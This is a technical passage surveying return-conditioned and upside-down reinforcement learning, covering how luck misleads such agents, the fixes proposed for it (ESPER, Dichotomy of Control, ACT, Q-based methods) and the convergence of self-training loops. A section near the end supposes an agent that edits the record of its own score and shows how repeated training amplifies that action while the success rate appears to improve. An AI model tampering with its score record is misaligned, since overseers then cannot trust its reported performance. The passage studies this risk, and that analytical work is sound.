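The gambling game fits this account if we imagine that a hidden coin toss before each game decides whether a0 will pay. Schmidhuber similarly describes randomness as an unobservable oracle that adds information to what the agent observes. In the log, a return of 5 means that the coin came up in the player's favor. Typing 5 into the model doesn't affect the next toss, but under Bayes' rule the 5 counts as evidence that the toss has already gone the player's way. A player who had seen the coin land favorably would be right to choose a0, but anyone else has to use the coin's ordinary probabilities, which give a0 an average return of −5.

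An agent's own past actions can mislead it in the same way. Ortega and colleagues consider a bandit with five arms, where the best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator without this knowledge pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best started at 20%, and the failure should reduce it to 8%. But if the imitator treats its own pull as though the expert had made it, the pull raises the probability to 60%, and the failure lowers it only to 33%. The imitator is then more confident in arm 3 after the failure than it was before the pull.

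Imitators that conditioned on their own actions settled on the wrong arm in two of three sample runs of 20 rounds each. When the researchers treated the actions as interventions, the imitators found the best arm in all three runs. The runs only illustrate the effect, but the calculation shows that it is systematic. A decision transformer also takes its past actions as input, so it could make this mistake if the logged agents knew something it can't observe. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations reveal most of the relevant hidden facts.

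Schmidhuber's 2019 report already included a remedy for random environments. The agent estimates the average reward for each action in each state and trains on these expected rewards instead of the rewards it happened to receive. In the gambling game, the algorithm would label every a0 game −5, every a1 game −2.5 and every a2 game 1. An agent with a target of 1 would then choose a2 every time.

If the next state is also random, Schmidhuber suggests estimating expected returns by dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that may follow. He acknowledges that this adopts central parts of traditional reinforcement learning. The method therefore does predict rewards in random environments, despite the report's subtitle, "Don't Predict Rewards". He also suggests giving the network the current time as an input, so that it can learn when each reward occurred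 and not be "misled by a few lucky past experiences". This might help the network distinguish one lucky moment in the log from the usual result, but it can't help an agent predict the next random outcome.

### Data collected for different goals

A different problem arises when an agent collects data while pursuing several goals. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach and colleagues show that one round of training on relabeled attempts then combines two steps:

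1. **Averaging.** The method mixes the policies for all the goals into one.
2. **Improvement.** For each goal, it increases the probability of actions in proportion to their chance of reaching that goal.

The conditioning step always helps, but the averaging step before it can do more harm than conditioning repairs. In a simplified version of one of their examples, action A leads to goal 1 70% of the time and to goal 2 30% of the time. Action B leads to goal 2 40% of the time and otherwise to neither goal. The agent starts with the best policy for each goal, always choosing A for goal 1 and B for goal 2, and pursues the two goals equally often. Averaging over the goals gives a policy that chooses each action half the time. Conditioning on reaching goal 2 then gives A a probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4) = 43%, and the chance of reaching goal 2 falls from 40% to 36%.

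The loss comes from attempts at goal 1 that reached goal 2 by accident. Relabeling treats these accidents as demonstrations of how to reach goal 2. If A had always led to goal 1, conditioning on goal 2 would have recovered B exactly.

In one of the paper's examples, a single round reduces the reward by about 13%. Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds can make a policy steadily worse, and that neither a larger network nor more data would prevent this. But on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, removing the averaging step improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the logged actions and 62% when they skewed the goals. The problem may not show up on the usual benchmarks because their data are spread fairly evenly over actions and goals.

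For a return-conditioned agent, every target return is a separate goal. If a user cares about only one outcome and the agent always pursues it when collecting data, there are no other goals to average over. Eysenbach and colleagues show that exact updates then lead to the best policy for that outcome. But removing the averaging doesn't help if the outcome is a bad one to pursue. In the gambling game, the best policy for earning exactly 5 points is to choose a0 every time.

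### A guarantee that allows losses

Russo proved that imitating successful trajectories never reduces the chance of success. Success here means the event the agent conditions on, so the guarantee doesn't cover the average return. In the gambling game, an agent that imitates the players who earned 5 points has a one-half chance of earning 5 points, compared with one-sixth for the logged players, but its average return is −5, compared with their −2.17.

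The guarantee does cover the average return if each trajectory counts as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. In the gambling game, returns run from −15 to 5, so a return of 1 would count as a success 80% of the time. Action a0 then succeeds 50% of the time, a1 62.5% and a2 80%. One round of imitating the successes gives the three actions probabilities of 26%, 32% and 42%, and raises the average return from −2.17 to −1.69. Brun and Sun's convergence result means that repeated rounds lead to choosing a2 every time.

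Any other definition of success is a *proxy* for the average return. This includes earning exactly 5 points or exceeding a threshold. Russo calculates how well a proxy works compared with the scaled return:

gain from the proxy / gain from the scaled return = √(action-influence of the proxy / action-influence of the scaled return) × alignment

The gain is the expected increase in the true return when the agent uses the new policy for one step. Action-influence measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. *Alignment* is the correlation, across the behavior policy's actions, between an action's value under the proxy and its value under the true return. The policy changes more when the proxy distinguishes sharply between actions, and alignment determines whether that change raises or lowers the true return.

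Applied to the gambling game, the formula reproduces the earlier results:

| Definition of success | Action-influence | Alignment | Gain relative to the scaled return | Change in average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled return | 0.037 | 1 | 1 | +0.47 |
| Exactly 1 point | 0.67 | 0.995 | 4.2 | +2.00 |
| Exactly 5 points | 2 | −0.81 | −6.0 | −2.83 |

A target of 1 is a very good proxy. It ranks the three actions correctly and separates them much more than the scaled return does, so a single round gains over four times as much. A target of 5 separates them even more but ranks the worst action first.

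Russo illustrates the same trade-off for thresholds with a 100-armed bandit. Ninety-nine arms have an average payoff of 0.5, but most of their payoffs are close to 0 or 1. The best arm averages 0.9, and most of its payoffs are near that value. The behavior policy pulls every arm equally often. Conditioning on a moderately high threshold works substantially better than conditioning on the scaled return, because the best arm's payoff usually exceeds the threshold and the other arms' payoffs usually don't. If the threshold is too high, the method selects volatile arms with poor averages and performs worse than the behavior policy.

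Russo varies the shapes of the moderate arms' payoff distributions. If they all have the shape in the middle of Russo's range, a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5, we can calculate the effect directly:

| Definition of success | Probability of the special arm | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (behavior policy) | 1% | 0.504 |
| Scaled return | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
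| Payoff above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

The threshold becomes harmful at about 0.97, where a moderate arm's return is as likely to exceed it as the special arm's. Even the best threshold leaves the average return near 0.51, because one round can't raise the special arm's one-in-a-hundred probability very much when the other 99 arms also exceed the threshold fairly often. A value learner with enough data would pull the special arm every time and average 0.9.

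Russo's theorem guarantees that conditioning raises the chance of exceeding the threshold, whether the threshold is 0.8 or 0.99. But the higher threshold lowers the agent's average payoff, and a user who checked only how often the agent exceeded its threshold would miss this.

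## Can luck be removed from the conditioning, and at what cost?

A return-conditioned agent stops favoring lucky actions if its target is the average return over possible chance outcomes instead of the return from a single attempt. Several research groups have built such agents since 2022, and some work well in random environments. But this approach requires estimating average returns, the part of reinforcement learning that upside-down agents were meant to avoid.

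### How large the failure is

Paster and colleagues measured the failure on three tasks. The first was their gambling game, for which they used a log of 100,000 steps from a player who chose actions at random.

The second task is Connect Four, in which two players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. An agent can win by playing well throughout, or by stacking four pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The million-step log combines games from a near-perfect player and from one that played only on the right.

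The third task is 2048, a puzzle in which equal tiles merge and a new tile appears in a random place after each move. The researchers shortened the game so that it ends when the player makes a 128 tile, which earns 1 point. The log contains 5 million steps from a mix of random and trained expert play.

The best possible average is 1 point in each task. The table compares the decision transformer at its best target return with conservative Q-learning (CQL) and with ESPER, the researchers' own fix.

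| Task | Decision transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | about 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's main table lists 0.8 for the decision transformer in Connect Four, but this is probably a misprint because, according to the text, the agent couldn't average more than 0.2, equivalent to winning 60% of games. A simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24, and the researchers found that the two kinds of network perform similarly.

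*ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which used the same 2048 log, counted 29,085 successes in 54,826 games, or 53%, so conditioning on success raised the success rate by only about 4 percentage points over a mixture that included a random player. When Paster and colleagues increased the training data from 5% of the log to all 5 million steps, the return-conditioned agent's results stayed the same, while ESPER's moved closer to the requested returns.

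This problem had not shown up in the standard benchmarks because the simulated robots are deterministic and the Atari games nearly so. In 2048, repeating a sequence of actions that worked before fails because the next tile may appear somewhere else.

### Driving behind an unpredictable car

In *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that drives behind another car on a straight road for 10 seconds. Half the time the car in front brakes hard at the last possible moment, and half the time it speeds away. The agent can't control which happens or tell in advance. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 points for a crash. The logged drivers ranged from cautious to reckless.

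| Driver | Average return | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer, highest logged return as target | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision transformer, best logged driver's average as target | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Plain behavior cloning | 58.0 | 100% |
| Villaflor and colleagues' planner | 78.5 | 100% |
| Best logged driver | 78.6 | 100% |

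The decision transformer crashed every time the car in front braked when its target was the highest logged return. The highest returns came from runs in which a fast driver happened to follow a car that sped away. The agent never crashed when the target was the best driver's average return, but it was too slow when the road was clear. A single target has to work in both situations, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in. Tuning the target helped, but Villaflor and colleagues described the best value as "quite arbitrary", and finding it required test drives.

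The evidence from more realistic simulations is weaker. The researchers trained agents on one simulated town with dense traffic and tested them in another. The decision transformer completed 92% of routes with the highest logged return as its target and 96% with a tuned target, compared with 95% for plain cloning. These are averages over three training runs, and the 92% had a standard deviation of 7 points. Implicit Q-learning, a value-based method, completed 99% and also drove fastest. On a harder set of city and highway routes, the decision transformer with the highest target scored 63 on an overall measure of driving, compared with 52 for cloning, but the decision transformer's results again varied widely.

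The planner avoids optimism by learning two models, one of how the agent might drive and one of how the world might respond. Each model has up to 16 settings, such as "follow closely" for the agent or "the car ahead brakes" for the world. The planner predicts the return for every combination, up to 256 in total, and picks the agent setting whose worst predicted return is highest. If one action returns 10 or −10 with equal probability and another returns 6 or 4, the planner takes the second because its worst return is 4 rather than −10.

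This rule doesn't require an average, but it can reduce the average reward. If the first action gave a reward of 10 or 3 with equal probability, it would average 6.5, but the planner would still choose the second action, which gives 5. Such caution is more suitable for driving than for a board game with nothing at stake.

### Replacing a return with a group average

ESPER keeps the decision transformer and changes the number in its input. Its training has three phases:

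1. **Grouping.** A network reads each complete trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. It tries to choose clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help predict how the environment responds.
2. **Averaging.** A second model learns the average return of the trajectories in each cluster.
3. **Imitation.** An ordinary return-conditioned model trains on the log, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

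The first phase sets two networks against each other. One tries to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. The clustering network tries to make that prediction harder:

clustering loss = −b × log P(action | state, cluster) + log P(next state | history, action, cluster)

The weight b was between 0.01 and 0.05 in the experiments. In the gambling game, if the clustering network separated the games where a0 gained 5 points from those where it lost 15, the cluster would reveal the payoff, so the second term would be high. A single cluster for all the games would reveal nothing about the payoff, but it wouldn't help predict the player's choice. The best compromise is one cluster for each action, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. An agent with a target of 1 then takes a2 every time.

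Paster and colleagues checked this explanation by training several versions of ESPER, with different settings, on the gambling game. The more the clusters helped to predict the environment's response, the worse the agent did.

In the game 2048, ESPER could win from 30% to 80% of games, depending on the target. The average returns it learned matched the skill of the players who produced the log, so it seems to have separated the expert's games from the random player's. If so, its score of 0.81 is roughly what an agent would get by imitating the expert.

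In a deterministic environment, the next state is already predictable, so the second term has nothing to remove. Each trajectory can have its own cluster, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. Its average score on the nine D4RL robot datasets was 64.2, against 62.7 for the researchers' decision transformer, so the correction does little harm to performance when luck plays no part.

The method is harder to use in random environments. It needs a reasonably accurate model of how the environment responds, because a poor predictor can't detect when a cluster reveals luck. Training two networks against each other is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and the same log can be clustered in many ways, some better than others. Paster and colleagues tuned the number of clusters and the weight b separately for each task.

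### Dichotomy of Control

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) point out two gaps in ESPER. First, its opposing network predicts only the next state, so luck can still affect the clusters if a random reward isn't reflected in the state. Second, the third phase can't distinguish clusters with the same average return. If drivers who pass an obstacle on the left earn as much on average as drivers who pass it on the right, an agent with that average as its target could mix the two behaviors.

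The theory behind an earlier version of ESPER contained an error, which appears in a deterministic task where the agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and the first choice doesn't affect the state in which it makes the second. Suppose one cluster contains the sequences 00 and 11, and the other contains 01 and 10. An agent without memory that imitates the first cluster chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability at both steps, so half of its sequences belong to the wrong cluster. Paster and colleagues corrected their theorem, which now requires an agent that remembers its history.

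Yang and colleagues prove that an agent without memory can still achieve the right average return if each reward and next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example, each step's reward then depends only on that step's choice, so both clusters have the same average return, and mixing up the sequences doesn't change it.

Their own method conditions on a *code*, a list of numbers that a network computes from the next 20 steps of a trajectory. The code may contain information about the agent's future actions, but it has to satisfy two conditions at every step:

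P(reward | history, action, code) = P(reward | history, action)

P(next state | history, action, code) = P(next state | history, action)

During training, another network learns to predict rewards and next states using the code, and the loss penalizes any improvement the code brings to those predictions. This resembles ESPER's grouping phase but covers rewards as well.

A value function learns the average return that goes with each code. When the agent starts a task, the algorithm randomly draws many codes from those likely in the starting state and uses the one with the highest estimated return, so users don't enter a target return. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate equals the agent's true average return if the code satisfies both conditions, the log reflects the real environment, and the networks learn their targets exactly.

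A simpler approach is to limit how much the code can reveal about the future in general. Yang and colleagues argue that this fails, because a strict limit removes information about the agent's actions along with the luck, so the agent can't learn distinct kinds of behavior, while a loose limit leaves luck in the code.

Dichotomy of Control tests its method on the earlier example in which half of the successes came from the bad action, with different amounts of randomness. Return conditioning averages 0.5 points in every version. The paper's method achieves the best possible average each time, which is 0.9 points when the good action succeeds 90% of the time.

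In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and often slides sideways. When only 30% of the logged actions were random, the decision transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. When 70% were random, the decision transformer had little advantage over plain cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. On robots with random noise in their movements, Dichotomy of Control generally did better than the decision transformer, especially on harder tasks such as controlling a simulated humanoid.

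These results support the theory, but the method can't stitch together good parts of different trajectories, because its codes describe logged behavior and its value function averages the returns of complete trajectories.

### Conditioning on the advantage

ACT, an agent by Gao and colleagues, first learns the value functions V(s) and Q(s, a) from the log. It then labels each logged action with its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), and trains a transformer to predict actions from the state, the history and the advantage. Another network sets the target by estimating an advantage near the highest in the data for each state.

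In the gambling game, the state's value is −2.17. The advantages of the three actions are −2.83, −0.33 and 3.17, whatever a particular game paid. An agent with a target of 3.17 always takes a2.

ACT succeeded in every game of 2048, compared with about 80% for ESPER. It also did better than the decision transformer on robots with noisy movements. On these tasks, a policy trained to clone the top 10% of the data did well at first but got sharply worse as training continued, apparently because it had learned the details of a few lucky trajectories.

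The improvement depends on accurate values. If e is the largest error in the estimated advantages, Gao and colleagues show that:

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − e / (1 − γ)

With the usual discount factor γ of 0.99, an error of 0.1 could cancel up to 10 points of estimated improvement.

ACT can rely less on its value functions, but its labels then include luck again. Values are hard to learn when rewards arrive only at the end of a task, so Gao and colleagues changed the label to the return that the trajectory actually earned minus V(s). This label needs no Q-function, but it contains all the luck in the return. They tested it on robots without random noise, where luck didn't matter. ACT averaged 81.7 across four datasets, compared with 62.7 for implicit Q-learning and 13.4 for CQL. The decision transformer, which uses no value function, averaged 88.0.

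A task with both late rewards and a lot of luck would be harder. Labels based on the actual return would give credit to lucky actions, and labels based on Q would suffer from poor value estimates. Q-based labels can still work in some such tasks, since ACT used them to solve the 2048 task, which has a late reward and random tiles. But the log had 5 million steps, and more than half of its games were successes.

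### The repairs of 2025 and 2026

Newer methods concentrate on stitching and on making agents follow the target more closely. Some also remove luck, but others make the problem worse.

Liu and colleagues condition their agent on the highest return that any logged trajectory earned from the agent's current state. They learn this target by *quantile regression*, which estimates a chosen percentile of the returns. The right percentile depends on how rare good attempts are. In a test maze where 10% of the logged trajectories reached the goal, the agent learned to stitch with the 95th percentile but not with the 85th. When only 1% reached it, the 99th percentile worked and the 90th didn't.

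In a random environment, a percentile high enough to select rare skilled episodes also selects rare lucky ones. In the gambling game, any percentile above the 83rd gives a target of 5 points, so the agent always takes the losing gamble a0. Liu and colleagues' theorem for random environments shows only that the trained agent approaches the ideal policy for the highest return in the data. In this game, that policy is to keep taking a0.

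They also built a version that adds a learned Q-function to the training. It averaged 85.0 on the nine robot datasets, compared with 76.4 for their decision transformer without the Q-function. This gain is much larger than the gain from better targets alone.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, use the Q-value itself as the target. They mainly consider agents that have to reach a goal, where Q can be the probability of getting there. The method has three parts:

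1. A generative model learns which goals tend to follow each state and action, and supplies an estimate of Q.
2. The policy learns to predict the action from the state, the goal and the estimated Q-value.
3. A further model estimates the highest Q-value among the logged actions in each state, and the agent uses this as its target.

Q averages over chance events, so this design would also remove luck if the estimates were exact. In the gambling game, only a2 has the highest Q-value, which is 1. Lei and colleagues prove that the third part finds the highest Q-value in the data as one setting approaches its limit, but the proof takes the first part's estimates as given.

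The paper's example shows how much this assumes. Going up from the start leads to a junction, and one of the two logged trajectories through it reached the goal, so the paper gives "up" a Q-value of one half. But the trajectory that reached the goal started somewhere else. The generative model has no complete trajectories from this start to this goal to count, so it has to generalize from that one to get one half. The method did better than earlier supervised methods on datasets designed to require stitching, which suggests that such generalization often works.

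Yang and Zhang's Q-ALIGN DT keeps the return as the target and uses a Q-function to correct the policy during training. It averaged 95.2 on the nine robot datasets, compared with 76.2 for the decision transformer. In two medium-sized mazes for a four-legged robot, it scored 85.6 and 76.2, while the decision transformer scored 4.3 and 1.2.

Their first theorem shows that the policy takes the action with the highest estimated value when the target is very high, which brings the method close to ordinary value maximization. A second theorem concerns how the Q-function learns. Each update uses the action the policy would take if given a target somewhat higher than the logged return. With no increase, the Q-function describes roughly the value of the logged behavior. With a large enough increase, it converges to the values of the best policy that the data support, which standard Q-learning also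 tries to compute.

The familiar difficulties come back too. Yang and Zhang keep the increase moderate because a larger one can make training unstable. They use the Q-function only to check which of two actions is better, because its exact values may be wrong. In the mazes, they had to train it with a different method.

Q-ALIGN DT was tested on standard benchmarks, which provide little evidence about luck. In the gambling game, its two training objectives would conflict. For a target of 5 points, imitation favors a0 and the Q-function favors a2. The result would depend on the weight of each objective, at least for targets that occur in the data.

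### A return to value learning

The repairs that remove luck by changing the target all estimate an expected return in some form. This is hard to avoid, because one logged game in which a0 gained 5 points and another in which a2 gained 1 don't show which action is better. To compare the actions, the algorithm has to combine the first game with those in which a0 lost. The driving planner uses the worst case instead of an average, but it still has to predict what the environment might do.

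Some methods make the estimate by averaging the returns of complete attempts. Others use *bootstrapping*, which means updating one value estimate from another, as conventional value learners do.

| Method | What the agent conditions on | Source of the value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ESPER | Average return of a cluster | Complete attempts |
| Dichotomy of Control | Code with the highest estimated value | Complete attempts |
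| ACT | Advantage | Bootstrapping |
| Lei and colleagues | Highest Q-value in the data | Generative model of future states |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Return, corrected by a Q-function | Bootstrapping |

Averaging complete attempts avoids the instability of bootstrapping, but it loses most of the ability to stitch together the best parts of different attempts. Bootstrapping can do this stitching, but an error in one state's value can spread to the states before it. ACT's results show both effects of bootstrapping, with a perfect score in 2048 but a lower score than the decision transformer's when rewards come late.

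When data are scarce, luck can still distort both kinds of estimate. Suppose a log contains 20 gambles that each win or lose with equal probability, and players tried each one three times. A given gamble has a 1 in 8 chance of winning all three times, so the chance that at least one of the 20 did so is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or 93%. If one did, an algorithm that correctly groups the attempts by gamble and averages the returns would estimate that this gamble always wins. A user who requests the highest average would then get an agent that takes it every time.

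More data would correct the mistake that comes from choosing the highest of many uncertain estimates. This is an improvement on ordinary return conditioning, which makes its mistake however large the log is. But value-based methods use pessimism because of this same problem with uncertain estimates. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control include no pessimism in their training losses, so they are exposed to an error that CQL was designed to prevent.

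The repaired agents still learn their actions by imitation, which has drawbacks. Gao and colleagues tested ACT on NeoRL, a benchmark with data from cautious policies. Over nine datasets, ACT averaged 50.1, the decision transformer 48.8, and CQL 56.1. The researchers suggest that CQL did better because it can search for promising actions that aren't in the data, at the risk of overestimating their value.

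Removing luck doesn't prevent an agent from choosing a rare action that reliably earns a high return. In the log where one apprentice in a million floods the workshop, the floods would form a cluster with the highest average return. If a user conditioned ESPER on that average, the agent would flood the workshop every time.

Dichotomy of Control carries less of this risk because it draws its codes at random. With 100 draws, it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing a code that leads to a flood. When the codes satisfy the two conditions exactly and the algorithm draws them as often as they occur in the log, the agent behaves with each code as the logged apprentices did. No kind of trajectory can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the log. This limit holds even in a random environment, where conditioning on the return could make floods on frozen days a million times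 as frequent. But the limit rises with the number of draws, and a user who wants higher returns has a reason to draw more codes.

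## What happens when the agent learns from its own attempts?

A fixed log limits how far conditioning can amplify a behavior. In a deterministic task with a single starting state, a target that covers the best tenth of the logged attempts can make a kind of trajectory at most ten times as common. An agent that adds its own attempts to the data can exceed this limit, because each round starts from the behavior the last round amplified. If every round targets the best tenth of the previous round's attempts, three rounds can make a trajectory up to 1,000 times as common.

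Upside-down agents have learned in this kind of loop since 2019. They act with a high target, train on their relabeled attempts, and receive higher targets as the best attempts in their buffer improve.

### The online decision transformer

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, brought the loop to decision transformers. Their network first trains on a fixed log. They then fill a buffer with the log's best trajectories, 1,000 of them for the walking and running robots, and repeat three steps:

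1. The agent makes one attempt with a fixed target, set at twice an expert's return. It samples its actions from the network's probabilities, so that attempts differ.
2. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the buffer.
3. The algorithm relabels the trajectories with their actual returns, and the network trains on them for 300 updates.

For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the target is 7,200 points. The loss is log loss plus a term that keeps the agent's actions from becoming too predictable, and neither part includes reward.

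This buffer discards old attempts whether they were good or bad. After the initial selection, the preference for reward therefore comes mostly from the target and partly from the sampling, which picks long trajectories more often. These tend to have high returns in tasks that reward the robot for every step it stays upright.

Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed target return worked better than one that followed a percentile of the returns in the buffer, so the target didn't have to rise. Lowering the fixed target to the expert's own return reduced performance by only a few points.

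The table compares the agent with implicit Q-learning, before and after 200,000 steps of practice. The first row averages eight datasets from simulated robots.

| Data | Online decision transformer | Implicit Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Eight robot datasets | 69.4 → 75.6 | 74.0 → 74.7 |
| Small maze | 53.1 → 88.5 | 87.1 → 89.5 |
| Small maze, varied starts and goals | 50.2 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 56.8 |

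The decision transformer improved more with practice than the method it was compared with, and caught up despite starting behind. But over 60% of its total gain on the robots came from one Hopper dataset, and its HalfCheetah scores barely changed.

Practice also changed how the agent responded to its target. Before practice, the Hopper agent's return rose with the target over a wide range. Afterwards, almost every target produced about the same return, so a user who requested a mediocre return would probably not get one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the network had concentrated on a single policy. The original log contained behavior at several levels of skill, but the agent had made all its own attempts with the same high target.

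### One step of imitation and one step of reward maximization

Russo proves that, in the simplest version of the loop, imitation and reward maximization take the same step. Suppose each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the network trains only on the agent's latest successes. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let ρ be the success rate of the policy that made the attempts. The imitation loss is:

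loss = −(average over successes of the sum of log P(action | state))

An average over successes equals an average over all attempts in which failures count as zero, divided by the success rate:

loss = −(1/ρ) × average over all attempts of (R × sum of log P(action | state))

Training changes the network's weights in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. With ∇ for the gradient, meaning the rate of change with respect to each weight, that direction is:

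−∇loss = (1/ρ) × average of (R × sum of ∇log P(action | state))

REINFORCE, a standard reward-maximizing algorithm, instead changes the weights in the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The success rate is the total probability of all successful trajectories. The gradient of any probability P equals P × ∇log P, and the log probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the agent's actions and terms for the environment's responses. The environment's terms don't depend on the weights, so they drop out:

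∇(success rate) = average of (R × sum of ∇log P(action | state))

The two averages are identical, which gives Russo's result:

−∇loss = ∇(success rate) / ρ

The imitation step therefore has the same direction as the REINFORCE step and differs only in length. The loss has no reward term because the filter has already applied the reward by giving every failed attempt a weight of zero.

The match holds only while the data come from the current policy. In the two-armed bandit whose arms succeed 10% and 90% of the time, the success rate is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the probability of choosing the better arm. Its derivative with respect to p is 0.8. At p = 0.5, the better arm produces 90% of the successes, so the imitation loss falls at a rate of 0.9/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 1.6 as p increases. This equals 0.8 divided by the success rate of 0.5, consistent with the identity.

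If the network keeps training on the same successes, p stops rising at 0.9, where the network's predictions match the data. REINFORCE would keep raising p, because the success rate still rises with p. The imitator also starts raising p again if it trains on successes from new attempts made at p = 0.9, because the better arm produces 98.8% of them.

Russo describes REINFORCE as the special case of success conditioning in which the agent collects new data after every update. An agent that collects data less often takes larger steps towards a temporary target. This can be more efficient, because the agent gets more training out of each batch of attempts.

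### A rare action over 25 rounds

Repeated success conditioning has a simple formula on a bandit. Each round multiplies the odds between two actions by the ratio of their success rates:

odds after n rounds = starting odds × (success rate of the first / success rate of the second)ⁿ

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio between them is 9. The probability of choosing the better arm starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9, 0.988 and 0.9986 over three rounds.

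Now suppose an agent has an unintended action that always counts as a success, such as editing the record of its own score. The agent takes this action once in a million attempts at first. Its ordinary actions succeed half the time, so the odds of the unintended action double each round.

| Rounds | Probability of the unintended action | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 50.1% |
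| 15 | 3% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 51% | 75.6% |
| 25 | 97% | 98.6% |

The success rate barely changes for 15 rounds, then climbs steeply. Someone watching only that number would see an agent getting much better at its task. The slow start might give people time to intervene, but only if they were looking for the action itself.

Every round is also conservative by Russo's measure, the chi-squared policy change, which never exceeds 0.125. By comparison, one round of conditioning on 106 liters changed the apprentices' policy by about 980,000. Many small updates can give an agent the same policy as one enormous update.

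The unintended action takes over faster on harder tasks, where the ordinary actions succeed less often. If the ordinary actions succeed 90% of the time, the unintended action needs 132 rounds to become the more likely choice, but if they succeed only 1% of the time, it reaches even odds in three rounds.

These figures assume unlimited data. With 1,000 attempts per round, there is a 0.1% chance that the action occurs in the first round, and an exact imitator would never take an action missing from its data. A neural network might still give a missing action some probability, and so might any method that forces the agent to explore.

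### Reward-weighted regression

*Reward-weighted regression*, an older algorithm, makes the same update. It imitates every attempt but weights each action by the return that followed it, so an action that preceded 8 points counts eight times as much as one that preceded 1 point. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) shows that one round multiplies each action's probability by Q(s, a) / V(s). This is Russo's formula for success conditioning with expected returns in place of success probabilities, and here too a round never lowers performance. The paper also proves that repeated rounds converge to the best possible policy, assuming exact updates and positive rewards.

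Negative rewards must be transformed first. In tasks of fixed length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Štrupl and colleagues show that other increasing transformations, including the popular exponential ones, can change it, contrary to what researchers had claimed. Suppose a gamble gives 10 or 0 points with equal probability, while a safe action always gives 6. The safe action has the higher average. With weights of exp(return/2), however, the gamble averages about 75 and the safe action about 20, so repeated rounds would converge to the gamble.

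In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) point out that an upside-down agent trained only on attempts that achieved their command would be doing reward-weighted regression. Its reward would be 1 for carrying out the command and 0 otherwise, so it would converge to the policy most likely to carry out the command. Actual upside-down agents also relabel failed attempts and learn from them, which gives them far more data but removes the guarantee that they converge to that policy.

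### When the loop gets stuck

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that the loop can fail in random environments even with unlimited data. "Diverge" here means that the agent doesn't reach the best policy, not that its numbers grow without bound.

The example has two rooms. The agent starts in room 0 and is commanded to end in room 0 half the time and in room 1 the other half. One action, "stay", ends in room 0 60% of the time, and the other, "go", ends in room 1 60% of the time. The best policy chooses "stay" when commanded to end in room 0 and "go" when commanded to end in room 1, and it succeeds 60% of the time.

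Suppose the agent already has this policy and trains on its own relabeled attempts. Of the attempts that ended in room 0, 60% used "stay" and 40% used "go". The new agent therefore stays only 60% of the time when commanded to end in room 0, and its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The success rate remains there because the agent still uses the two actions equally often over both commands, so every later round of training produces the same policy. An agent that starts by choosing actions at random also ends up at 52%.

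Training only on the attempts that ended in the right room would avoid the problem. The odds of the correct action would rise by a factor of 1.5 per round, and an agent that started by choosing at random would choose correctly more than 99% of the time after 12 rounds.

Eysenbach and colleagues describe the same fault, in which relabeling mixes the policies for different goals. Štrupl and colleagues give a general condition for it. If two goals call for different final actions, and every action has some chance of reaching either goal, the loop can't converge to the best policy. They also note that Schmidhuber originally proposed this form of the loop only for deterministic environments, but later researchers also used it in random ones.

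The loop loses little performance when the environment is nearly deterministic. If each action in the two-room example worked 99% of the time, the loop would settle at 98.02% instead of the best possible 99%. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) prove a similar but much more general result. The loop converges to optimal behavior in deterministic environments, and it comes close to optimal behavior in nearly deterministic ones after any fixed number of rounds. They extend the second result to unlimited rounds in two special cases, one of which requires the nearby deterministic environment to have a single best policy.

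Elsewhere the loop can be unstable. The researchers describe a random environment in which a tiny change in the transition probabilities makes the agent's chance of carrying out its commands jump. The policy can also jump when performance doesn't. For example, under repeated success conditioning, if two actions both succeed 50% of the time, the agent keeps its initial mixture forever, but if one succeeds 50.0001% of the time, the agent eventually takes it every time. The success rate hardly changes, but any side effects of that action now occur on every attempt.

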